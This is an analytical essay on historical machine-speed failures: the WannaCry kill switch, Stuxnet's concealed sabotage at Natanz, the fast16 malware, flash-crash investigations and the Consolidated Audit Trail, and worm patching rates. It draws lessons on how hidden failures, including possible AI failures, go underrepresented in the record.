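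He obtained a copy of the worm, ran it on an isolated machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain, a long string of random-looking letters. He registered the domain at once, as he had routinely done with several thousand others in the past year. Malware often contacts its owner's server for instructions, so by registering an unclaimed domain Hutchins could count the infected machines that contacted it and have their owners warned.

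WannaCry used the domain differently. Each new copy tried to reach it before doing anything else, and went on to encrypt files and attack other machines only if it got no answer. Once Hutchins's server began to answer, new copies worldwide quit.

Nobody understood this for hours. Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at another company asked Hutchins for his sample and could not get it to do anything, which puzzled them both. Hutchins was too busy keeping his overloaded servers running to find out why. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. Five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption, and they briefly believed they had locked everybody's files. Another researcher, Darien Huss, had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice,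 and it encrypted his test machine only when the domain was blocked.

The check was most likely meant to keep researchers like Hutchins from studying WannaCry. Researchers often run malware in a closed test environment that answers every web request, so that the malware behaves as if it were online. An answer from a domain that does not exist reveals the trick, and the malware can quit before anyone learns much. Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers intended this but implemented it badly. He compares it with the malware Necurs, which looks up five random domains and quits only if all five return the same address, so nobody can stop it by registering one of them. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock* (2019), a study for the security company Sophos, also considers a deliberate off switch possible but less likely.

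### How many machines it reached

WannaCry had spread freely for at least five and a half hours when the domain went live. Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, estimates in *WannaCry* (2017) that the worm had by then encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines. Over the next two weeks, it got into another 2 to 3 million but quit without encrypting anything. The company also says that the domain averted 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". That figure counts events, and one unpatched machine could account for many of them. Hutchins later wrote that the worm had spread to between 3 and 16 million computers, but the upper figure appears to be this count of events.

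Even the lower figures are rough. The server recorded about 727,000 internet addresses, but all of a company's computers can share one address. To estimate the number of machines, Kryptos Logic had to make an assumption about how often people restart Windows.

The damage in England is better documented. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). It locked 34 of those trusts and 595 general practices out of devices. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England, which leads the service, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. Urgent referrals for possible cancer were cancelled for at least 139 patients. There were no reports of harm to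 patients, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances or the appointments cancelled at general practices.

The other 46 trusts reported disruption without infection. Some had shut down e-mail and other systems as a precaution because central advice did not reach them early enough. This made them even harder to reach, as it had the sites that turned off mail during the Morris worm. Staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never rehearsed it locally. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. and declared a major incident at 4:00, but it was not settled who would lead the response until 6:45. By then, new copies of the worm had been harmless for a good part of the afternoon.

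The National Audit Office says WannaCry was stopped in the evening. That is around when Hutchins confirmed what the domain did, but by his account he had registered it in the afternoon, before he knew it would stop the worm. The hours saved were probably valuable. Of the 34 trusts that lost devices, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions, and NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions before the domain was live.

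### How much of it was luck

Hutchins's employer disliked the story of the accidental hero, with some reason. Finding and registering such domains was Hutchins's job, and someone else in that line of work might well have done the same later that day. It was lucky, however, that the worm contained a check that an outsider could satisfy by buying a domain name.

The stop was also fragile because it worked only while the server kept responding. Attackers soon flooded the server with traffic, some of it from Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices. Some internet providers and companies may have blocked the domain because they mistook it for part of the attack. On their networks, the worm would have received no response and continued encrypting files.

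Anyone could also remove the check from a copy of the worm, and people did. Some of the first altered versions looked for a different domain instead. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one that its researchers neutralised on 15 May by registering the new domain, which about one machine a second then contacted. Kryptos Logic says that these versions hardly spread, and wonders why anyone able to edit the worm would leave a check in it.

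Other versions had no working check. Researchers examined one on 14 May, two days after the outbreak. It could spread freely, but the archive that held its encryption program was corrupt, so it didn't lock anyone's files. In late 2018 Sophos's software was still blocking millions of attempts to infect its customers' machines, and this version was the most common. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 altered versions. All of them bypassed the check, some through a change of two bytes, and all had a corrupt archive.

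This was a second piece of luck, though the sample exaggerates it. Owners would have noticed a version that encrypted files and cleaned or replaced the machines, so the harmless versions were more likely to survive until 2018. Still, there is no record of a large second wave of encryption, although the conditions for one existed. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, only 44% of England's general practices had installed the necessary patches, so many machines would still have been vulnerable to a working copy without the check released that weekend. The original worm was also still active two years later. One of the researchers who ran the domain said that the domain prevented about 60 million encryption attempts in June 2019.

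NotPetya, which began spreading in Ukraine six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, had no such switch to stop it from outside. It arrived in an update to widely used accounting software and made files unrecoverable on the machines it reached. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger a network of patched ones. Companies as large as the shipping firm Maersk lost most of their computers and had to rebuild their networks.

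The comparison is imperfect, because NotPetya spread mainly inside organisations and did not scan the whole internet as WannaCry did. A kill switch like WannaCry's might have come too late for firms whose networks NotPetya overran quickly. But the comparison shows that defenders' success against WannaCry in May owed little to any general ability to stop worms. They had the same tools in June, along with a recent, widely publicised warning about the same flaw.

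### A stop designed in advance

The E-mini's Stop Logic also halted a failure before anyone had diagnosed it, but the exchange had built it for that purpose. Its staff knew what would trigger it and what it would do, and traders could not remove it. Hutchins registered the domain without knowing what effect that would have. His colleague's report was mistaken but could have been true, since a worm's author could as easily write a program that does its damage when the domain responds. Registering unknown domains is a reasonable gamble during an outbreak, but defenders cannot rely on it.

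Hutchins now argues for stops that defenders install themselves. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) proposes that companies isolate a computer and lock its user's account as soon as certain alarms go off, without waiting for an analyst. He would start with alarms that are almost never false, such as one for a program copying stored passwords out of memory. Most security software can already respond this way. Companies hold back because they don't want to interrupt work, and many instead switch on every possible alert, which overwhelms their analysts with false ones.

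He supports the case with figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, criminals who had broken into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to reach another or to gain greater access, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, flyingpenguin agrees with his recommendations but objects that he trusts these numbers and dismisses one about attackers who use AI, from the same press release. The objection is fair, but the argument for automatic isolation does not depend on the exact figures. Hutchins says a company can take days to get from the first alert to a finished repair, because several departments have to agree on what to do.

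Automatic isolation also makes false alarms less harmful than they would have been in an internet-wide quarantine. If the software wrongly cuts off one employee's computer, the company can reconnect it, and that person loses only a little time. Recovering a whole network that a worm has encrypted is harder. Because the company owns the machines, it can accept the risk of false alarms without asking anyone else, whereas the quarantine that Moore and colleagues simulated needed dozens of competing carriers to agree on a filter within minutes.

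## Stuxnet and damage that stays hidden

WannaCry's victims knew at once that something was wrong because they received a ransom demand. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, gave the plant's staff very little to notice. An early version was in circulation by November 2007, but no security company recognised any version until June 2010. Although Stuxnet worked slowly, it technically meets the definition of a machine-speed failure because it could do most of its damage before anyone understood it.

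No government had publicly taken responsibility for Stuxnet by 2013, according to ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013). Many people believe the United States and Israel built it.

### What the operators saw

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Natanz connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges were an old design and often broke. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Iran coped by building new centrifuges faster than existing ones broke, and by fitting valves that cut off a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running.

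Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, ran the valves and motors. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers. Stuxnet infected the Windows computers, used them to insert its own code into the controllers, and hid that code from anyone who checked.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, describes how the early version attacked the valves. The worm first waited about 30 days, until the plant was running steadily, and then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings. Next it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not get out, and replayed the recording in a loop so that the operators saw nothing unusual. After about two hours, or once the pressure near the gas inlet passed five times normal, it opened most of the other valves and started again. It did this to only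 six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

A later version, from June 2009, changed the speed of the motors instead. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) gives the schedule. After about 13 days of normal running, the worm raised the motors' drive frequency from roughly 1,000 hertz to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes slowing the motors almost to a stop and speeding them up again, and it then kept alternating between the two changes. In each cycle of some 53 days, it interfered with the centrifuges for 65 minutes, less than a thousandth of the time. An engineer who inspected the motors at a random moment would almost certainly have found them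 running normally.

Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the valve attack, though many accounts say it did so during the speed attack too. The speed attack suspended the plant's own control program. The speeds stored in the controller then stopped updating, so a display that used them would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner thinks experienced engineers would sooner or later have caught this cruder trick with their diagnostic software, and that anyone who took off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slowing down together.

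Langner also argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage small. Breaking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led to an investigation, and Iran could have replaced them, since in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. His inference about the attackers' intent comes from the code, and it is persuasive because the speed attack left the plant's protection system working, although a few lines copied from the valve attack would have disabled it.

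### From 2005 to June 2010

Most of these dates come from Symantec's two reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | The attackers register servers that the early version will contact |
| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits a copy of the early version to a public malware-scanning service |
| 22 June 2009 | The attackers build the first known version that changes motor speeds; it infects a target about 12 hours later |
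| 4 July 2009 | The early version stops spreading, as its authors had programmed it to |
| March 2010 | A new version appears that spreads through a flaw in Windows shortcut files |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reports the worm |
| February 2013 | Symantec announces that it has identified the early version |

The server registration suggests that the project had begun by 2005, but not that a working worm existed then. The upload in 2007 is firmer evidence. It also gave antivirus companies a chance to discover the worm, since they use the collection it was uploaded to, but none of them understood the file. Langner writes that it looked like an ordinary or perhaps pirated Siemens project, and that the only odd thing about it was a missing copyright notice.

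VirusBlokAda, which in Langner's words "practically stumbled over the malware", found Stuxnet through the way it spread. The company's report described the shortcut flaw that let the worm run from a USB stick, and included no evidence from broken centrifuges.

Other malware was already exploiting the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used in November 2008, though nobody identified the flaw at the time. In April 2009 a security magazine, *Hakin9*, published details of a second flaw that Stuxnet used, in how Windows computers share printers. Microsoft patched it 17 months later, after Symantec had found Stuxnet using it. An earlier patch would have closed one of the worm's routes, but nobody at Natanz would have learned from it that the worm existed.

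### Spreading further and getting noticed

The early version exploited no flaws in Windows and spread only inside project files for the Siemens software, so a person had to carry or send an infected file to the next computer. The 2009 and 2010 versions could also copy themselves through shared folders, shared printers and USB sticks, and they used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who once carried the worm into the plant, and so needed it to spread there on its own.

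Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the infections, but Symantec cautions that it recovered few samples from 2009, so the true share may be different. VirusBlokAda reported the worm three months after the attackers released that version. By late September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, a similar number to what Slammer had infected in ten minutes, and some 60% of them were in Iran.

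According to Langner, Stuxnet spread through contractors who took infected laptops from one client to the next. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet, because an infected controller held none of the code the worm needed to spread and the worm never tried random internet addresses. The attackers also limited the spread by making each copy on a USB stick delete itself after infecting three computers.

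Still, each new infection gave someone else a chance to notice the worm. Suppose each infected computer had a one in 10,000 chance of leading a capable researcher to examine it. With 100 infected computers, the chance of discovery would be about 1%. With 1,000 it would be just under 10%, and with 100,000 discovery would be almost certain. The later versions probably also raised the risk per computer, because they exploited unpatched flaws and used stolen digital certificates to look like legitimate software, both of which interest antivirus researchers.

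The attackers gained little from most of that risk. Slammer did its damage through the traffic it generated, so spreading faster did more harm, but Stuxnet could do its intended damage only at a plant configured like Natanz. A copy in an unrelated factory was useful only if somebody later carried it to the right place, and meanwhile it could expose the operation. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted these infections as necessary to reach their target. Langner goes further and speculates that by 2009 they no longer cared much about discovery, and may have seen some benefit in showing what such a weapon could do.

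Researchers analysing the later, noisier versions of Stuxnet in 2010 also found the early version's code for the quieter valve attack, which was still there but switched off. Langner thinks the early version might never have come to light without the later ones.

### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). It is based on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. In one section of 18 cascades, 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the turn of the year, out of a peak of 8,692.

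Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. At that rate the plant would have lost as many as 870 a year. Losing 1,000 in a few months was well above normal, but not far enough above it to rule out explanations other than sabotage. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together, though it is unclear why they would have run for months first. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. The head of the atomic energy agency said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm, while President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

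Researchers disagree even more about the delay to the nuclear programme. Langner estimates two years but concedes that nobody knows how many controllers the worm infected. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and suggests that Iran may have benefited overall, because the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix (Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program*, 2013). The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown in enrichment. It also reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

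The stock figures show that Stuxnet didn't cripple production, but they don't show how much Iran would have produced without the worm, so a modest delay remains possible. Output rose even while the centrifuges were breaking, although Albright and colleagues point out that it stayed far below what the machines should have produced. On this evidence, Stuxnet probably broke many of the 1,000 centrifuges, but a delay of two years is hard to support. The uncertainty may be permanent, because an attack that imitates ordinary breakage leaves few traces to count afterwards.

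The reaction window lasted more than two years if the early version did any damage, and about seven months, from June 2009 to early 2010, if only the later one did. Either would have been enough time because the remedy was simple, but engineers had no reason to look for an infection. Langner explains that they could have found an infected computer by searching for a single file name with the tools built into Windows, and could then have reloaded the controllers from a clean machine.

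### A sabotage program from 2005

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of fast16, an older sabotage program that had escaped public notice for more than 20 years. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the program's main components to the summer of 2005. The program altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that the software produced wrong answers, but it did not damage machinery directly.

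Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) found that the malware targeted simulations of nuclear detonations in two commercial programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Fast16 altered a simulation only if it included high explosives and a material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an explosion compresses it. The malware then gradually reduced the calculated pressure, so the error grew without an obvious jump. It left most simulations, such as those of car crashes, unchanged.

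A user who repeated the calculation on another computer would normally have discovered the fault, so Fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network to make them give the same wrong answer. It was built not to leave that network, and it did not install itself where it found certain security products. Its developers put concealment ahead of spread much more strictly than Stuxnet's developers did in 2010.

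Nobody knows what the tampering achieved. Fast16 had separate rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which suggests that the operation went on for years. The rules for one older build seem to have been added after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older build, and that the attackers then targeted that build too, but it calls this evidence anecdotal.

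Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that the program was deployed against Iran and is probably American. The published evidence is indirect. Researchers have linked LS-DYNA to Iran's past weapons work, and the name fast16 appears in a leaked list that the US National Security Agency used to avoid interfering with friendly operations and those of other countries. The entry's instruction to the agency's operators was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

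### What the record leaves out

Someone uploaded fast16's main file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, nearly a decade before SentinelOne published its analysis. When the analysis came out, only one of the service's many antivirus engines flagged the file, with limited confidence. The early version of Stuxnet had likewise sat unrecognized in a collection for more than five years. SentinelOne warns that other important tools may still be sitting in such collections. McDonald and colleagues add that there were other versions of Stuxnet that nobody has recovered.

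Researchers find a hidden program more easily when they already know a similar one. In October 2011 a Budapest laboratory alerted Symantec to Duqu, a program for espionage. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, describes it as nearly identical to Stuxnet, which the three could tell because they had already spent months taking Stuxnet apart. Researchers don't have this advantage when a hidden program is unlike any they know.

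A list of known failures is therefore a biased sample, and anyone who uses it to judge how much warning an AI failure would give has to allow for that. If loud and hidden failures were equally common, and people eventually recognised 95% of the loud ones but only 5% of the hidden ones, the list would contain 19 loud failures for every hidden one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that hidden failures are rare. The real percentages are unknown because nobody can count undiscovered failures. Even the hidden failures on the list are unrepresentative, since most of what people know about Stuxnet comes from its noisiest versions.

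The gap is probably widest for sabotage, because nobody is trying to conceal an accidental failure. People soon notice a worm that overloads networks or a program that buys billions of dollars of unwanted shares. But an accidental fault that wears out equipment a little early, or makes a calculation slightly wrong, could pass for bad luck or poor workmanship, as the breakages at Natanz did.

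## How long it takes to find out what happened

Researchers needed years to work out what Stuxnet had done because its developers hid its effects. Even failures that everyone notices immediately can take months to explain, and some have no agreed explanation.

### Four kinds of knowledge

People dealing with a machine-speed failure want to know how to stop it, in what order events occurred, what caused them and who was responsible, but they seldom learn all four at once. In the flash crash of 2010, a price movement alone triggered the Chicago exchange's software to pause trading, so the pause required no inquiry. The SEC published testimony containing a first chronology on 11 May, five days after the crash. By 18 May, regulators' staff had produced a 151-page preliminary report, for which they had collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) found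 it "not very illuminating" about why prices had collapsed.

On 30 September 2010, SEC and CFTC staff attributed the flash crash of 6 May to a large seller in an already thin market. Police arrested Navinder Sarao almost five years after the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea did not settle whether he had helped to cause the crash.

Researchers had found the flaw behind Slammer six months before the outbreak, so the cause was partly known in advance. Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites knew enough to filter the worm. Six days after it, Moore, Paxson and colleagues announced their analysis of how the worm had spread in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003). Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author. In the case of WannaCry, Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm and learned only hours later that he had done so.

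How long it takes to find a cause also depends on how far back people look. Citigroup's trader noticed the mistaken order within minutes, but it was two years before regulators published their account of why the bank's controls had let it through. At Knight Capital, staff needed to know which code was sending the orders, while the SEC also wanted to know why that code was still on the servers nine years after the firm had stopped using it.

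### Minutes of failure, months of inquiry

The table compares how long five failures lasted with how long it took to publish an authoritative account of each.

| Failure | Duration | Authoritative account | Delay | Delay divided by duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | about 2 days | GAO report, June 1989 | about 220 days | about 110 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | researchers' analysis, January 2003 | 6 days | about 860 |
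| Flash crash, 2010 | 36 minutes | CFTC and SEC staff report, September 2010 | 147 days | about 5,900 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | SEC settlement order, October 2013 | about 440 days | about 14,000 |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | 12 minutes | report by five agencies, July 2015 | 271 days | about 32,500 |

The durations are not strictly comparable, because Slammer's ten minutes cover only its spread, while the 36 minutes for the flash crash run from the start of the large selling program to the E-mini's near-complete recovery. The ratios are large mainly because the failures were so short, so the delays are more informative. Slammer and the Treasury event lasted about equally long, but Slammer took six days to explain and the Treasury event took nine months.

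Worms are easier to explain than market crashes because every infected machine holds a copy of the program. Slammer's program fit into a single packet. The Morris worm was much larger, but programmers at MIT had decompiled it about 36 hours after its release, seven months before GAO reported on it. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini in the days around the flash crash, and many belonged to firms that keep their programs secret. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts cannot see how those programs worked, and cannot rerun the day with one of them removed to see what would change.

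Knight's delay, by contrast, is long because the account in the table is a legal settlement. Reaching it required time to establish violations and agree on a penalty, as well as to find the fault.

### Scattered records and disagreeing clocks

Many traders suspected from the start that buyers had withdrawn from the share markets on 6 May 2010. To check this, SEC economists needed the order books for thousands of shares, because records of completed trades do not show cancelled offers. Some exchanges could supply their books. Staff tried to rebuild the others from separate logs kept by exchanges and brokers, but failed. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2012), when it ordered a new system, that staff could not put events from different sources in the right sequence or reliably remove duplicate orders.

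Suppose a broker receives an order to sell 1,000 shares and sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The broker and both exchanges each keep a log. Someone who adds up the logs without linking the entries for the same order counts 2,000 shares for sale instead of 1,000, and so overestimates the selling pressure.

Only one system, the electronic blue sheets, identified brokers' customers. It listed completed trades by date but not by time, and left out orders that never traded. One customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Reconstructing one day's trading in one share could take hundreds of requests, and a broker might need weeks to answer each one in full. The industry regulator FINRA had more detailed order records, but they omitted activity on the exchanges. FINRA's checks rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, which firms then had to correct. If one firm reported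 sending an order and another had no record of receiving it, neither corrected the mismatch, so a small part of the record stayed wrong permanently.

Small clock errors matter because markets react to each other so quickly. In 2010, orders in New York shifted 7 or 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. If the New York clock had been 20 milliseconds slow, the shift would have been logged about 12 milliseconds before the price change, and an investigator could have wrongly concluded that a fall in prices had started in New York.

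Coarse data can hide such reactions altogether. Menkveld and Yueshen used snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds, long enough for a price change to reach New York and a reaction to return to Chicago between two snapshots. Aldrich and colleagues argue that studying causes in such a fast market requires the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, which they obtained for the E-mini. Using separate records of SPY trades, they also found the late price reports, which nobody had previously described. Researchers were still correcting the order of events in January 2016, more than five years after the crash.

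But better records do not guarantee an explanation. For the 2014 Treasury event, the agencies had individual firms' trades and orders, and after 271 days they still could not attribute it to any single cause.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The main US response to the slow inquiry was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to hold every order in US shares and share options. Each firm that handles an order reports what it did, and the database links these reports so that regulators can follow the order from the first broker to a trade or a cancellation. In the example above, they would see one order for 1,000 shares that was split in two.

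The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, and ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it in July 2012. The original proposal required real-time reporting, and the SEC estimated that the system might cost about $4 billion to build. The final rule dropped the real-time requirement and, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* explains, barred the exchanges from requiring data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The audit trail can therefore shorten an inquiry, but it cannot help anyone stop a crash.

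The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016, and the exchanges reported the system fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Building it cost more than $500 million, according to *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, a note by the law firm Katten. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, according to the agency's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, though cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Heavier trading explains part of the overrun. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system received 154 trillion. Because the data grew about tenfold while running costs were just over four times the estimate, each record cost less than planned.

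Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the system. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, and had left the system's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court did not object to the formula for sharing costs. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) set up a temporary arrangement under which nobody may bill brokers after 31 March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that too. In May 2026 the industry group SIFMA asked to support them, in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order the system at all.

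In January 2026 the SEC responded to privacy objections by ending the audit trail's collection of customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they must ask the brokers who the customer is, often through the old blue sheets. The audit trail is now much more useful for establishing the order of events than for identifying who was responsible.

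Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the SEC also has data deleted after three years, although it generally has five years to bring a fraud case. The group defends the audit trail by citing three prosecutions that relied on it, including one over a scheme that made at least $47 million by trading ahead of an asset manager's orders. These cases are good evidence that the audit trail helps catch misconduct, but none of them involved reconstructing a market-wide crash, which is why the system was created.

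On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail and paying for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that firms would still submit substantially the same information. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could therefore comply and still differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for a price change to travel from Chicago to New York about a dozen times.

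A larger gap is that the audit trail doesn't cover futures or Treasuries. If the events of 6 May 2010 happened again, regulators would have the share orders by the next morning, but they would need other records for E-mini futures, where the steep fall began.

### Protection before explanation

Protection against the next failure can come before the last one is explained, as the reforms of 2010 show. On 20 May, two weeks after the crash, Schapiro testified that the SEC and the exchanges were designing pauses for single shares "even as we work to understand the causes". The exchanges began using them on 10 June, according to Exegy's *Navigating Consolidated Audit Trail*. That was 35 days after the crash and 112 days before the final staff report. According to the CFTC, the advisory committee made its recommendations on 18 February 2011, eight months after the pauses began.

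Regulators could move this fast because the pauses respond to a falling price and would work in much the same way whether the cause was one large seller, a spoofer or late price data. Knight's attempted repair, by contrast, depended on a guess about the cause that turned out to be wrong. An unnecessary pause stops trading for a few minutes.

Waiting for the final report would have left single shares without this protection for about 80 more trading days. One market-wide flash crash had occurred in the roughly 1,270 trading days up to early 2011, which implies about a 6% chance of another during the wait. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and the risk may well have been higher while the conditions behind the crash persisted.

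Acting early also had drawbacks. The first version of the rule was crude, and the SEC did not approve the price bands that replaced it until 31 May 2012. Regulators also designed the pauses before studying in detail how trading in one security depended on prices in another, and that dependence caused trouble in August 2015. Another four months of study probably would not have revealed the problem, because the final report had been available for almost five years by then.

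Even when investigators explain a failure quickly, systems can remain vulnerable. Six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw, which was already well understood.

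## What computer security changed after each outbreak

In mid-November 1988, about two weeks after the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, to coordinate the response to future outbreaks. According to GAO (1989), CERT consisted of a five-person centre at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. It was funded by DARPA and expected to need that money for three to five years.

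During the Morris worm outbreak, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. CERT, set up afterwards, gave them one place to report to. DARPA (1988) explained in its announcement that no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of computer, so CERT would put outside experts in touch with affected users and the authorities.

CERT could recommend a repair, but it had no authority to make a vendor write one or a site install it. GAO found that many system managers did the job part-time and would rather spend the time on their own research. Others feared that a new version would bring new errors, and some sites didn't know who their system managers were. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the flaws it used. One explained that a single fix required about 12 patches because it sold several kinds of computer, each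 with several versions of Unix.

Intruders quickly exploited delays in patching. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file transfer program. In November and December intruders used the flaw to break into Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Mitre had patched many of its computers but not the one they entered, and Livermore was still waiting for another vendor's version of the patch.

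Other organisations set up teams like CERT, starting with the Department of Energy in February 1989. The new teams had trouble working together across languages and time zones, which became obvious when the Wank worm spread in October 1989. They formed an association, FIRST, the following year. Coordination was still weak a decade later. When the ILOVEYOU virus spread by e-mail in May 2000, the US government failed to detect it early and warn its own agencies, and most of them were affected, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000).

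### One month's warning or six

The warnings about Code Red were much better. On 18 June, Microsoft urged every administrator to install the patch immediately in *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), though Moore, Shannon and Brown's study of the worm dates the patch eight days later. CERT also issued an advisory, and by 20 June AusCERT had published the warning in Australia as *Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001). A month later the worm infected more than 359,000 machines.

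Other large worms also arrived well after the patch.

| Worm | Patch | Outbreak | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |

Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured how quickly administrators patched a known flaw. On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a server, and released a patch the same day. Rescorla had advance notice and was ready to test 891 web servers twice a day. Each test sent the server a piece of data one byte too long. A patched server refused it, while an unpatched one accepted it without harm.

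Administrators had fixed 16% of the servers within a day, 20% or 23% within a week (the paper gives both figures) and just under a third within two weeks. After three weeks, almost nobody else fixed theirs. When a worm called Slapper began exploiting the flaw on 13 September, 45 days after the patch, nearly 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. News of the worm set off another round of patching, but that also levelled off, and Rescorla projected that about a third of the servers would never get the fix.

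The study suggests that a longer warning lead helps very little after the first few weeks. Rescorla fitted the share of vulnerable servers, in percent, with the curve

V = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

where t is the number of days since the announcement. After 31 days, Code Red's interval, the curve gives 61%. After 185 days, Slammer's interval, it gives 60%. The five extra months would have protected about one server in a hundred. The curve rests on four weeks of data from one flaw, so the second figure is an extrapolation, and over six months some owners would replace their servers anyway. But it helps to explain how Slammer could find so many victims half a year after the patch.

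These administrators should have been better than most, since they had chosen to run security software and many were experienced with Unix. In a message to other network operators, Donelan (2004) described a similar pattern, the "40/40 rule", in which about 40% of vulnerable machines get the patch before an attack and about 40% after it, whatever the publicity. This rule of thumb is based on experience rather than measurement. Even Microsoft had left some of its machines unpatched against Slammer. A spokesman, quoted on the NANOG mailing list (2003), said that the company, like the rest of the industry, struggled to get every machine patched.

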